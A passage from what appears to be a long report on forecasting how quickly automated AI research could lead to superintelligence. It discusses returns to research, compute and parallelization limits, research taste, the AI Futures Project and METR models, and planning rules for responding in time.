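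A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, unless compute grew.

Small experiments may help developers get around the shortage, because developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale are informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, a one-off gain of this kind leaves Whitfill and Wu's conditions unchanged, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. The TasteVal results are encouraging, but they cover only eight tasks. More efficient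 algorithms don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale training in the same proportion.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which AI expands chip production. These figures are judgements, but 50% seems reasonable for software because r is near the threshold and the evidence on compute is mixed.

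### Training runs and generation time

In the growth equation, every improvement takes effect at once. At an r of 2.09, the ninth doubling takes about seven hours, far less time than a frontier training run takes.

Suppose AI researchers benefit from new software only once every three months, when the next model is ready. With Chan and colleagues' central values, nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates, because the first three-month generation multiplies software quality by 1.4 and the ninth by 3.5.

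Generation time also determines whether growth can reach a mathematical singularity, a date by which A passes every finite level. In the standard equation, any r above 1 produces one, and Chan and colleagues' central values put it at month 19. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. A real loop moves in steps that each add a finite amount. If each step takes some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so A is still finite then, however much each step adds.

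A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity. If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so even a fixed improvement per generation would produce a singularity.

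A third possibility, between exponential growth and a singularity, is that the growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. Ord considers this the default for any loop with a minimum generation time. If a capability measure A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would point to a future singularity. But if the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, A would be finite on every date.

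This matters less for the lead time than for the theory, because superintelligence presumably needs a finite number of doublings. What matters to a planner is how short a generation can get. Ord thinks a minimum is likely, and describes growth in four phases:

1. Progress is exponential at the speed of human research.
2. The growth rate climbs as AI shortens each generation.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and progress is exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven rate.
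4. Progress levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

On this view, the most useful number is the doubling time in the third phase. It could be short enough to be dangerous even if progress accelerated no further. If AI research ran steadily at ten times its previous speed, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress.

More efficient methods can shorten training runs, and some self-improvement loops don't need them. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which would let forecasters replace the three months in the illustration with a measured figure.

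### Data and tasks that AI can't yet do

AI has learned mostly from text on the internet and from demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may have little to demonstrate to an AI that surpasses them.

In mathematics and coding, developers instead have models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change some code and quickly measure whether the result is better. It suits biology less, because the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. AI can also filter data or build new practice problems.

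A shortage of data might therefore do little to slow the loop but still delay superintelligence, which also has to master fields like biology. Ord makes a similar point about software efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers. This matters for weapons planning because the loop could produce an outstanding programmer long before an outstanding materials scientist.

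Research tasks that only people can do are another limit. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, adding compute to run more AI researchers helps less and less unless the number of people doing those tasks grows too. This limit doesn't affect the 17-month calculation, which starts at full automation, when no such tasks remain.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors caused growth to reach a singularity within six years. Tasks that resisted automation did not change the outcome as long as AI took over the other tasks fast enough.

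The six years can't be compared directly with the 17 months, because the simulation covers the wider economy and ends at a singularity, not at a tenfold pace. The simulation shows that progress needn't stall if the software loop is too weak by itself. Its main weakness is the condition about speed. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would delay the rest.

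### Dividing the work among millions of AI researchers

The growth equation keeps λ the same however many researchers there are, which implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a top researcher couldn't do that, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries build on earlier ones.

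Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit to the model. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time without duplicating each other's work. It includes tools for dividing a project, coordinating its parts and combining the results. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on a single problem.

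The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the research workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology it is developing, an explosion still happens, but later. If they are slower still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies.

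AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without any training. This could bring a large one-off gain. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train teams of AIs that differ more in how they think than people do.

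The limit could apply from the first day of full automation. The jump from a few thousand human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million is larger than the 512-fold growth over the nine doublings that follow. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about shortening their estimate of the first doubling time just because the workforce is so much larger.

Trammell proposes an experiment that could replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

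### More AI researchers and better ones

The growth equation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Progress depends on the slower of the two, because the tasks left to people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and developers have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks if only capability improves. Each has its own version of r that has to be above 1.

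For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year in natural-log units, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test set. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, because compute is fixed in the model. With a horizon that doubles every 131 days, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) would raise the returns to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the tighter constraint.

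Tadepalli then ran the model with 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and including them would lower the share.

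The lead time is very sensitive to the efficiency figures. In the standard equation with β at 1.01, lowering r from 1.39 to 1.07 increases the time for nine doublings from 17 months to 34. With an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 as well, the first doubling takes nine months instead of four and a half, and the total rises to about 67 months.

Better data on efficiency would narrow the forecast from Tadepalli's model more than better data on any other input. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by a factor of ten. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

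## Forecasting the lead time with milestones, simulations and judgement

The growth equation does not specify how many software doublings lead to superintelligence. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project instead start by naming the capabilities that AI must reach on the way. They estimate the time between these milestones, simulate the whole path many times with different inputs, and then adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out.

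In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland put the median time from the automated coder to superintelligence at two years and gave roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Both figures combine simulation with a good deal of judgement.

### Human research time divided by a speed-up

The project's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, explained the reasoning in a companion forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used ASI and three earlier milestones:

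- A superhuman coder does coding tasks as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its compute.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at all AI research, with the same speed and number of copies.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher.

For each gap, they estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI help or extra compute, and how many times faster AI would make the work. Four years of human research at five times the normal speed takes 0.8 years. The actual time should be shorter because AI keeps improving between milestones, so their simulation raised the speed-up gradually from one milestone's value to the next.

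The table below shows their central estimates. The last column comes from a simplified version of the simulation, in which the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each unit of work.

| Gap | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
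| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

On these figures, AI gets through 118 years of human research in about ten months. The full simulation gave a median of 13 months, with an 80% interval from three months to more than 70 years. The upper end is high because some runs sample an enormous value for the time humans alone would need to close the last gap. For example, a million years of human research would take 500 years even at 2,000 times human speed.

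Kokotajlo and Lifland had some basis for their speed-up estimates. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to test. To estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher, they relied mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

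They had much less to go on for the human-only times. For the first gap, they considered four cases:

- The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher (15%).
- It only needs new training environments, which would take people about two years to build (25%).
- It needs training that also uses much more compute, which would take about five years of software progress to make affordable (30%).
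- It needs a scientific advance, which would also take about five years (30%).

The forecasters mostly extrapolated for the later gaps. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was the difficulty of knowing how to ask anyone about human-only years. Nobody has experience of improving on a superhuman researcher without AI help.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this method. Instead of assigning a speed-up to each milestone, it calculates the pace of research from compute, coding labour and the quality of research decisions. It also lets compute grow. The AI Futures Project divides the path into three stages, although the same formulas apply throughout:

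1. **Automating coding.** The model extrapolates METR's time horizons as compute and software improve, up to a horizon that the forecaster considers long enough for an automated coder.
2. **Automating research taste.** This stage runs from the automated coder to an AI that matches the top human researchers, at which point AI research no longer needs people.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself until it reaches ASI and, eventually, the limits of intelligence. In some runs this stage takes months. In others the explosion fizzles out, and ASI has to wait for more compute.

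Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. If two teams with the same chips each run 100 experiments and one learns five times as much from them, that team has five times the research taste.

The lead time covers the second and third stages, and research taste matters more than coding in both. A project with unlimited coding labour would soon run short of compute for experiments. Lifland recalled that in the model, infinite coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold. Better research taste eases the compute shortage, at least until taste reaches its own limit.

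### Why research taste sets the pace

Better taste produces better software, which produces AI with better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r expresses the same comparison in terms of the number of researchers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that making software ten times as efficient requires the total research done so far to grow eightfold, and that AI running on the new software has ten times the taste. The next tenfold gain needs eight times as much research as the last, but research accumulates ten times as fast, so the gain takes 80% as long. If taste had improved only fivefold, the next gain would take 60% longer than the last.

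The model's estimate of how fast research taste improves has two parts. The first is the difference in taste between a median and a top researcher at an AI company, which comes mostly from surveys. Lifland's central estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. The second is how quickly AI moves through that human range, which the project estimated from other skills where AI has already done so. Neither part provides direct evidence about an AI far above the best human, so the model has to extrapolate beyond the human range, where the value of research taste is unknown.

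With Lifland's central estimates, taste alone does not produce acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time. If, for illustration, the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at the *AI 2027* ratio and 13 years at the newer one.

The uncertainty around that central case is large. Gains in taste alone made successive doublings faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% the effect was at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Runs without this effect could still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because growing compute and better coding also help. The chance of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the *AI 2027* median was also 38%, by coincidence.

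### Adjusting the result by judgement

Lifland raised the model's chance of ASI within one year of the automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He raised the three-year chance more mainly because automated chip-making and wider economic automation take time to have an effect. He also expected developers with plenty of AI labour to move into research that needs less compute.

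Lifland thought that unknown mistakes in the model would, on balance, make the real lead time longer, but he gave more weight to the reasons for a shorter one. He adjusted the start date in the other direction, putting the arrival of the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, partly because unknown errors had made the previous model too optimistic.

Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards a shorter lead time, and said he had "just eyeballed" the distribution. He trusted the model less for the lead time than for the date of the automated coder. He thought that disputes about how to model this period mattered more than better values for the inputs, and he expected little new evidence about it during 2026.

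*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the project, later adjusted the estimated time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To represent faster chip production, he capped each run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal chances. To represent steps that can't be sped up, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These adjustments are easier to check than a curve drawn by eye, because someone who disagrees can change the cap or the minimum and recalculate.

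Subtracting one median date from another is also an unreliable way to calculate the lead time. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts were three years apart (2032 and 2035), but the median gap between them was only about 1.25 years. The figures differ because the wait for the automated coder and the gap after it both have long tails. Suppose the two are independent and each is equally likely to last one, two or six years. Each has a median of two years, but their total has a median of seven, so subtraction gives a gap of five years instead of two.

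The lead time may also depend on when it starts. In the AI Futures Model, an early automated coder usually means a short lead time, because its early arrival implies that modest inputs produce large gains in capability. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up more sharply than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo was not sure that the correlation is real. A late start would give developers more time to accumulate chips, and the later stages could then go extremely fast.

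### Davidson and Houlden's simulation and METR's simpler model

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the period after AI takes over AI research, with compute held fixed. It starts from trends in how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, raises those rates to account for better performance at the same compute, and converts all the gains into an equivalent number of parallel workers.

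The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure than a number of workers, and Tadepalli's objection to counting better researchers as more researchers supports this view. But efficiency trends have a longer record than research taste, which hardly anyone had measured when the AI Futures Model came out. The difference in assumptions about compute matters more in practice. Davidson and Houlden's approach suits the question of what software could do alone, but a planner who wants a calendar date also has to include the chips that developers will buy in the meantime.

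METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* responds to the complexity of the AI Futures Model. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it in about 15 hours in early 2026, cut the parameters from 33 to 8. He mainly objected to a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubted that anyone can estimate it well because time horizons are too poorly defined.

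One reason to include the parameter is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length in effect has an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches. Lifland also argues that an AI capable of a 100-year project already has most of the skills for a 500-year one. Both arguments make it plausible that the trend will bend upwards at some point, but they are little help in estimating when, and the forecast date depends on that timing.

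Kwa left the parameter out and cautiously assumed that the trend doesn't bend upwards, that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that people have to do whatever remains. If AI does half of the tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the other half and the work goes twice as fast. If it does 99% of them, the work goes 100 times as fast, before allowing for limited compute and diminishing returns to labour.

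Even so, the median date for 99% automation was 2032, and most runs produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much better AI has to become to take over more tasks. Under Kwa's range for the second input, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a 1,000-fold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute.

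Kwa's model supports the view that research could speed up enormously without an upward bend in the time-horizon trend or superhuman research taste, so the start of the lead time depends less on the disputed parameter. But the model has no separate term for research taste and stops at the automation of AI research, so it does not estimate the lead time or test the second and third stages of the AI Futures Model.

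### What moved the forecasts

News reports on these forecasts usually focus on when superhuman AI will arrive. That date has moved a lot, often because the predicted start date moved while the lead time stayed about the same.

| Update | Date of full coding automation | Lead time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Up to 5 years later | Longer | Changes to the model |
| April 2026 | 1.5 to 2 years earlier | Almost unchanged | New data |
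| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Training runs lengthen it, better taste shortens it | Both |

With its central inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The newer AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this roughly five-year difference to the newer model's smaller estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up progress before coding is fully automated. The older model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI doubled research productivity, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation.

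Another year came from including experimental compute, which the older model had left out, and another from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. The remaining year came from changes to other inputs, with 0.6 years of it due to time horizons at an 80% success rate growing more slowly than expected. New measurements therefore explain only a small part of the delay.

The mistake about easy ideas affected the start date in *AI 2027* but not the one-year lead time. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the lead-time forecast compared people and AI at the same milestone, where they would face equally hard problems. The lead time grew mainly because the project replaced its guess about how fast research taste improves with an estimate based on AI's record at other skills.

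The forecasters' personal estimates moved less than the model's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their past and current median dates for AI that matches top experts. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then rose to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by November 2025. Articles that reported a sudden delay had often compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which is normally later.

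The forecasts became shorter again in early 2026, this time mainly because of new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because METR had revised its test and new models had stayed on the fast trend, the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also relied on judgement. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one.

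Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The data led them to expect the lead time to start sooner, but hardly changed their estimate of its length.

### The August 2026 update

By August, the project had two more ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

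Kokotajlo estimated that AI was letting programmers work at twice their unaided speed, a gain of 100%. He expected the gain to double every five months and an automated coder to need a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. If AI had been adding only 4% to programmers' speed, his rough lower bound, the date would be about two years later. That is a large error, but much smaller than the 21-year range that Kwa objected to.

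All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence that the dates are right, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. With one exception, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland and colleagues acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. The agreement is also no evidence about the lead time, because the methods differ only in how they date its start.

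Two other changes did affect the lead time. The added delay for training runs made it somewhat longer. Lifland also raised his estimates of research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. He now assumes that a top researcher gets four times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does, and that AI's taste improves about 10% faster than he had thought.

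In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The TasteVal results support the same conclusion. If AI already has good taste when coding becomes fully automated, the second stage could be very short. But both tests used problems that were already defined, so they provide little evidence about AI's ability to set the direction of a whole research programme.

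The August update was still the latest on the AI Futures Project's site on 24 November 2026. It came before METR's November estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is faster than the 4 and 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted in April. If they use the new figure, their time-horizon method will probably give an earlier start.

The project also publishes scenarios, which are easy to confuse with its forecasts. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted. The scenario is a policy recommendation, and the 2030 date is part of its story, with no probability attached.

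### Surveys and forecasting markets

Surveys and markets offer a check on a small group's judgement, but mostly about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. The two events sound similar, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had not thought either question through. As of December 2025, combined forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. These forecasts don't cover the time from AGI to superintelligence.

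Repeated surveys are more informative because they show whether the same kinds of people change their minds as evidence comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated in June a question about AGI that the institute had first asked in summer 2025. The survey also asked for near-term forecasts of METR's time horizons, which can be checked fairly soon to see whose expectations were accurate.

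A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is not enough to make someone reliable on the lead time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree by many years about when human-level AI will arrive, if one thinks benchmarks reveal little about progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

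Surveys are probably most useful to lead-time forecasts as a source of inputs. The project asked researchers how much better their best colleagues are than the median, and how much a tenfold cut in experimental compute would slow them down. Researchers can answer these questions from experience, but nobody has experienced the step from an automated coder to superintelligence.

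## Why the forecast stays wide before self-improvement begins

A forecast of the lead time can go wrong for four reasons, and only some of them fade once AI is improving itself.

| Source of error | Example | Once the loop is running |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | The returns to research, r, could be 0.9 or 1.9 | Shrinks slowly, as each gain shows how soon the next one follows |
| Chance | A discovery expected this month could take a year | Shrinks in months, but not as a share of the time left |
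| Form of the model | The growth equation may leave out a delay or a ceiling | Shrinks only for levels of capability that AI has already reached |
| Missing data | Companies keep their best measurements private | Shrinks only if companies publish more |

Li and colleagues worked out the effects of the first two mathematically for an idealised loop, and they warn against reading their paper's dates as forecasts of real AI development. They start from the growth equation with Chan and colleagues' central values, but replace its smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. Each discovery multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next discovery likely to come sooner.

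With randomness added, a singularity is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date becomes a range. The model's waiting times end at the singularity, so superintelligence would come earlier if it needs only a finite number of doublings.

### When r is close to 1

Li and colleagues showed the effect of uncertainty about r by choosing a prior, a spread of probabilities over its possible values. They matched it to the 90% interval for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. Under this illustrative prior, r exceeds 1 with probability 0.743. If it does, the median wait for a singularity is 17.3 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7.4% more than ten. Including the cases where r is 1 or less, there is roughly a 37% chance of a singularity within 17.3 months and a 31% chance of none within ten years.

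A different prior changes these numbers a lot. If we repeat the calculation with the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, the probability that r is above 1 is 0.97. The median wait is then about seven months, and only 3% of cases take more than five years.

In both versions the mean wait is infinite, even though a singularity is certain whenever r is above 1. The reason is what happens just above the threshold:

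1. With smooth progress and the same starting pace, the wait is about 6.4 months divided by (r − 1). It is 64 months if r is 1.1, 54 years if r is 1.01 and 536 years if r is 1.001.
2. Values very close to 1 are unlikely but possible. Under the computer-vision prior, and given that r is above 1, there is about a 13% chance that it lies between 1.01 and 1.1. The chance that it lies between 1.001 and 1.01 is about 1.2%, and the next band down has about 0.12%.
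3. A mean adds up each wait multiplied by its probability. Each band is about a tenth as likely as the one before but has waits ten times as long, so every band adds about the same amount, roughly 20 months.
4. There is no end to the bands between 1 and 1.01, so the total grows without limit.

Half of the waits are under a year and a half, so the infinite mean is no reason to expect a long wait. Medians and percentiles summarise the forecast better than an average, which would depend on where the forecaster cut off the tail. The centuries-long waits are unrealistic because they assume that nobody adds chips or finds a new kind of algorithm in the meantime.

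The formula in the first step can also be used to decide what is worth measuring. If better data ruled out values of r between 1 and 1.2, every remaining case above the threshold would take 32 months or less. Finding out whether r is 1.8 or 2.0 would change the answer by less than two months.

### Chance in when discoveries arrive

Suppose r is known to be 1.39. The width of the forecast then depends on the size of each discovery. If each one doubles software quality and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the mean wait is 19 months, and 90% of waits fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. At the same underlying pace, discoveries that each improve quality by 1% give a range of only 15.5 to 17.9 months, because short and long gaps between discoveries mostly cancel out. Discoveries that each improve quality tenfold give a range of 6.9 to 57 months.

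Li and colleagues choose the size of a discovery freely, since nothing in the real data directly corresponds to it. Progress probably comes in both small and large steps. Engineers make many small efficiency gains, but the arrival of reasoning models looks more like one large jump.

The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same however long we watch the loop run. Each discovery shortens every future gap between discoveries by the same percentage, so the expected wait and the uncertainty around it shrink in proportion. If each discovery is one doubling of software, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 10 to 32 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and two to seven months when it is one month.

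The forecast date also jumps earlier with each discovery and drifts later between discoveries, which could mislead a planner. A slip of a few weeks is, by itself, weak evidence that progress has stalled.

### A planning rule in doubling times

Because the range keeps the same proportions, Li and colleagues can state a deadline as a current pace instead of a calendar date. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a response in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. With doubling-sized discoveries, there is a 95% chance that at least 2.148 expected doubling times remain. The response has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 12 ÷ 2.148, or about 5.6 months.

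Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from 4.5 months, which is already too short. On these assumptions, a twelve-month response has to begin before AI fully automates the research. If it begins on the day that happens, it has a 14% chance of coming too late.

The cut-off is proportional to the length of the response, so a six-month response can wait until the doubling time is 2.8 months, while a three-year response has to start when it is about 17 months. Smaller discoveries allow more delay. At the same underlying pace, a twelve-month response could wait until the doubling time is 3.5 months if each discovery were worth 1%, but would have to start at a doubling time of 7.8 months if each were worth a factor of ten. The response also has to start earlier if r is higher. Since the rule is based on the time left until the singularity, anyone worried about a lower level of capability has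 less time than it allows.

### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how long a planner who wanted proof that progress is accelerating would have to wait under very favourable conditions. Their observer sees every discovery, knows the starting pace, and knows how much each discovery would speed up the next if the loop were accelerating. After a set number of discoveries, the observer decides once whether progress has been steady or accelerating from the start. The chance of error must be at most 5% in each case.

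For small discoveries, the number needed is about 3.19 divided by ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the speed-up from one discovery. A doubling-sized discovery makes the next one arrive 1.31 times as fast, so ℓ is 0.27 and the formula gives 7.6, or about eight discoveries. The expected wait would then be roughly an eighth of the original.

A doubling is too large for the formula to be exact. The paper's table gives nine discoveries, because the error is still 6.4% after eight and falls to 3.3% after nine. By then, 1.7 months of the expected 19-month wait remain (8.8%), and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

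| Gain from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) |

An observer would have most of a year's warning if progress came from many small discoveries, but almost none if it came from a few large ones, because there would be too few gaps between them to compare until very late.

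Real observers would probably need about 1.6 times as many discoveries because they have to estimate the starting pace, although Li and colleagues haven't proved that figure. Checking after every discovery would also give them more chances to raise a false alarm. And they have to judge what counts as a discovery. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, so a count of new ideas would have changed.

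But the calculation covers only what an observer can learn from the timing of discoveries. An auditor inside a company can also see how much of the work AI is doing, how much compute the company has added and where projects are getting stuck. METR used this kind of evidence in its assessment of Anthropic, although the public can't see most of it. Inside access could give an earlier warning than the table suggests.

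### Doubt about the form of the model

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive growth curve to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, recall that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The forecast was wrong despite the long record of data because it used the wrong equation.

The evidence for the AI growth equation covers a narrower range of conditions than its users need. Economists have checked the equation against growth of a few per cent a year, and the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all of the AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

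One change to the equation can matter more than all the uncertainty about r. The middle case for experimental compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* requires dividing r by three. If compute stays fixed, doing this to Li and colleagues' prior cuts the probability that r is above 1 from 74% to about 0.3%. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same data and got opposite answers on compute. When the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts in December 2025, changes to its model caused most of the delay.

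#### Delays in the loop

In Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay between a discovery and its use in research prevents a singularity, however large r is, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. A minimum generation time has the same effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for the same reason.

Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, Li and colleagues find that the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold (ten doublings) would reach a millionfold (twenty doublings) about half a year later. Under these assumptions the singularity never arrives, but a forecaster could still give a date for twenty doublings. The proof also requires every improvement to go through the delay, so it doesn't cover AI agents that improve their own tools immediately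 while the next model is in training.

The wait also depends on how developers choose to use their AI workforce, which no measurement can establish before they decide. If they permanently assign half of it to safety or other work, the wait in the version without a delay becomes about 2.6 times as long. If the share they divert rises with capability, reaching 47% when software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better, the singularity turns into ordinary exponential growth.

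#### What early measurements can't settle

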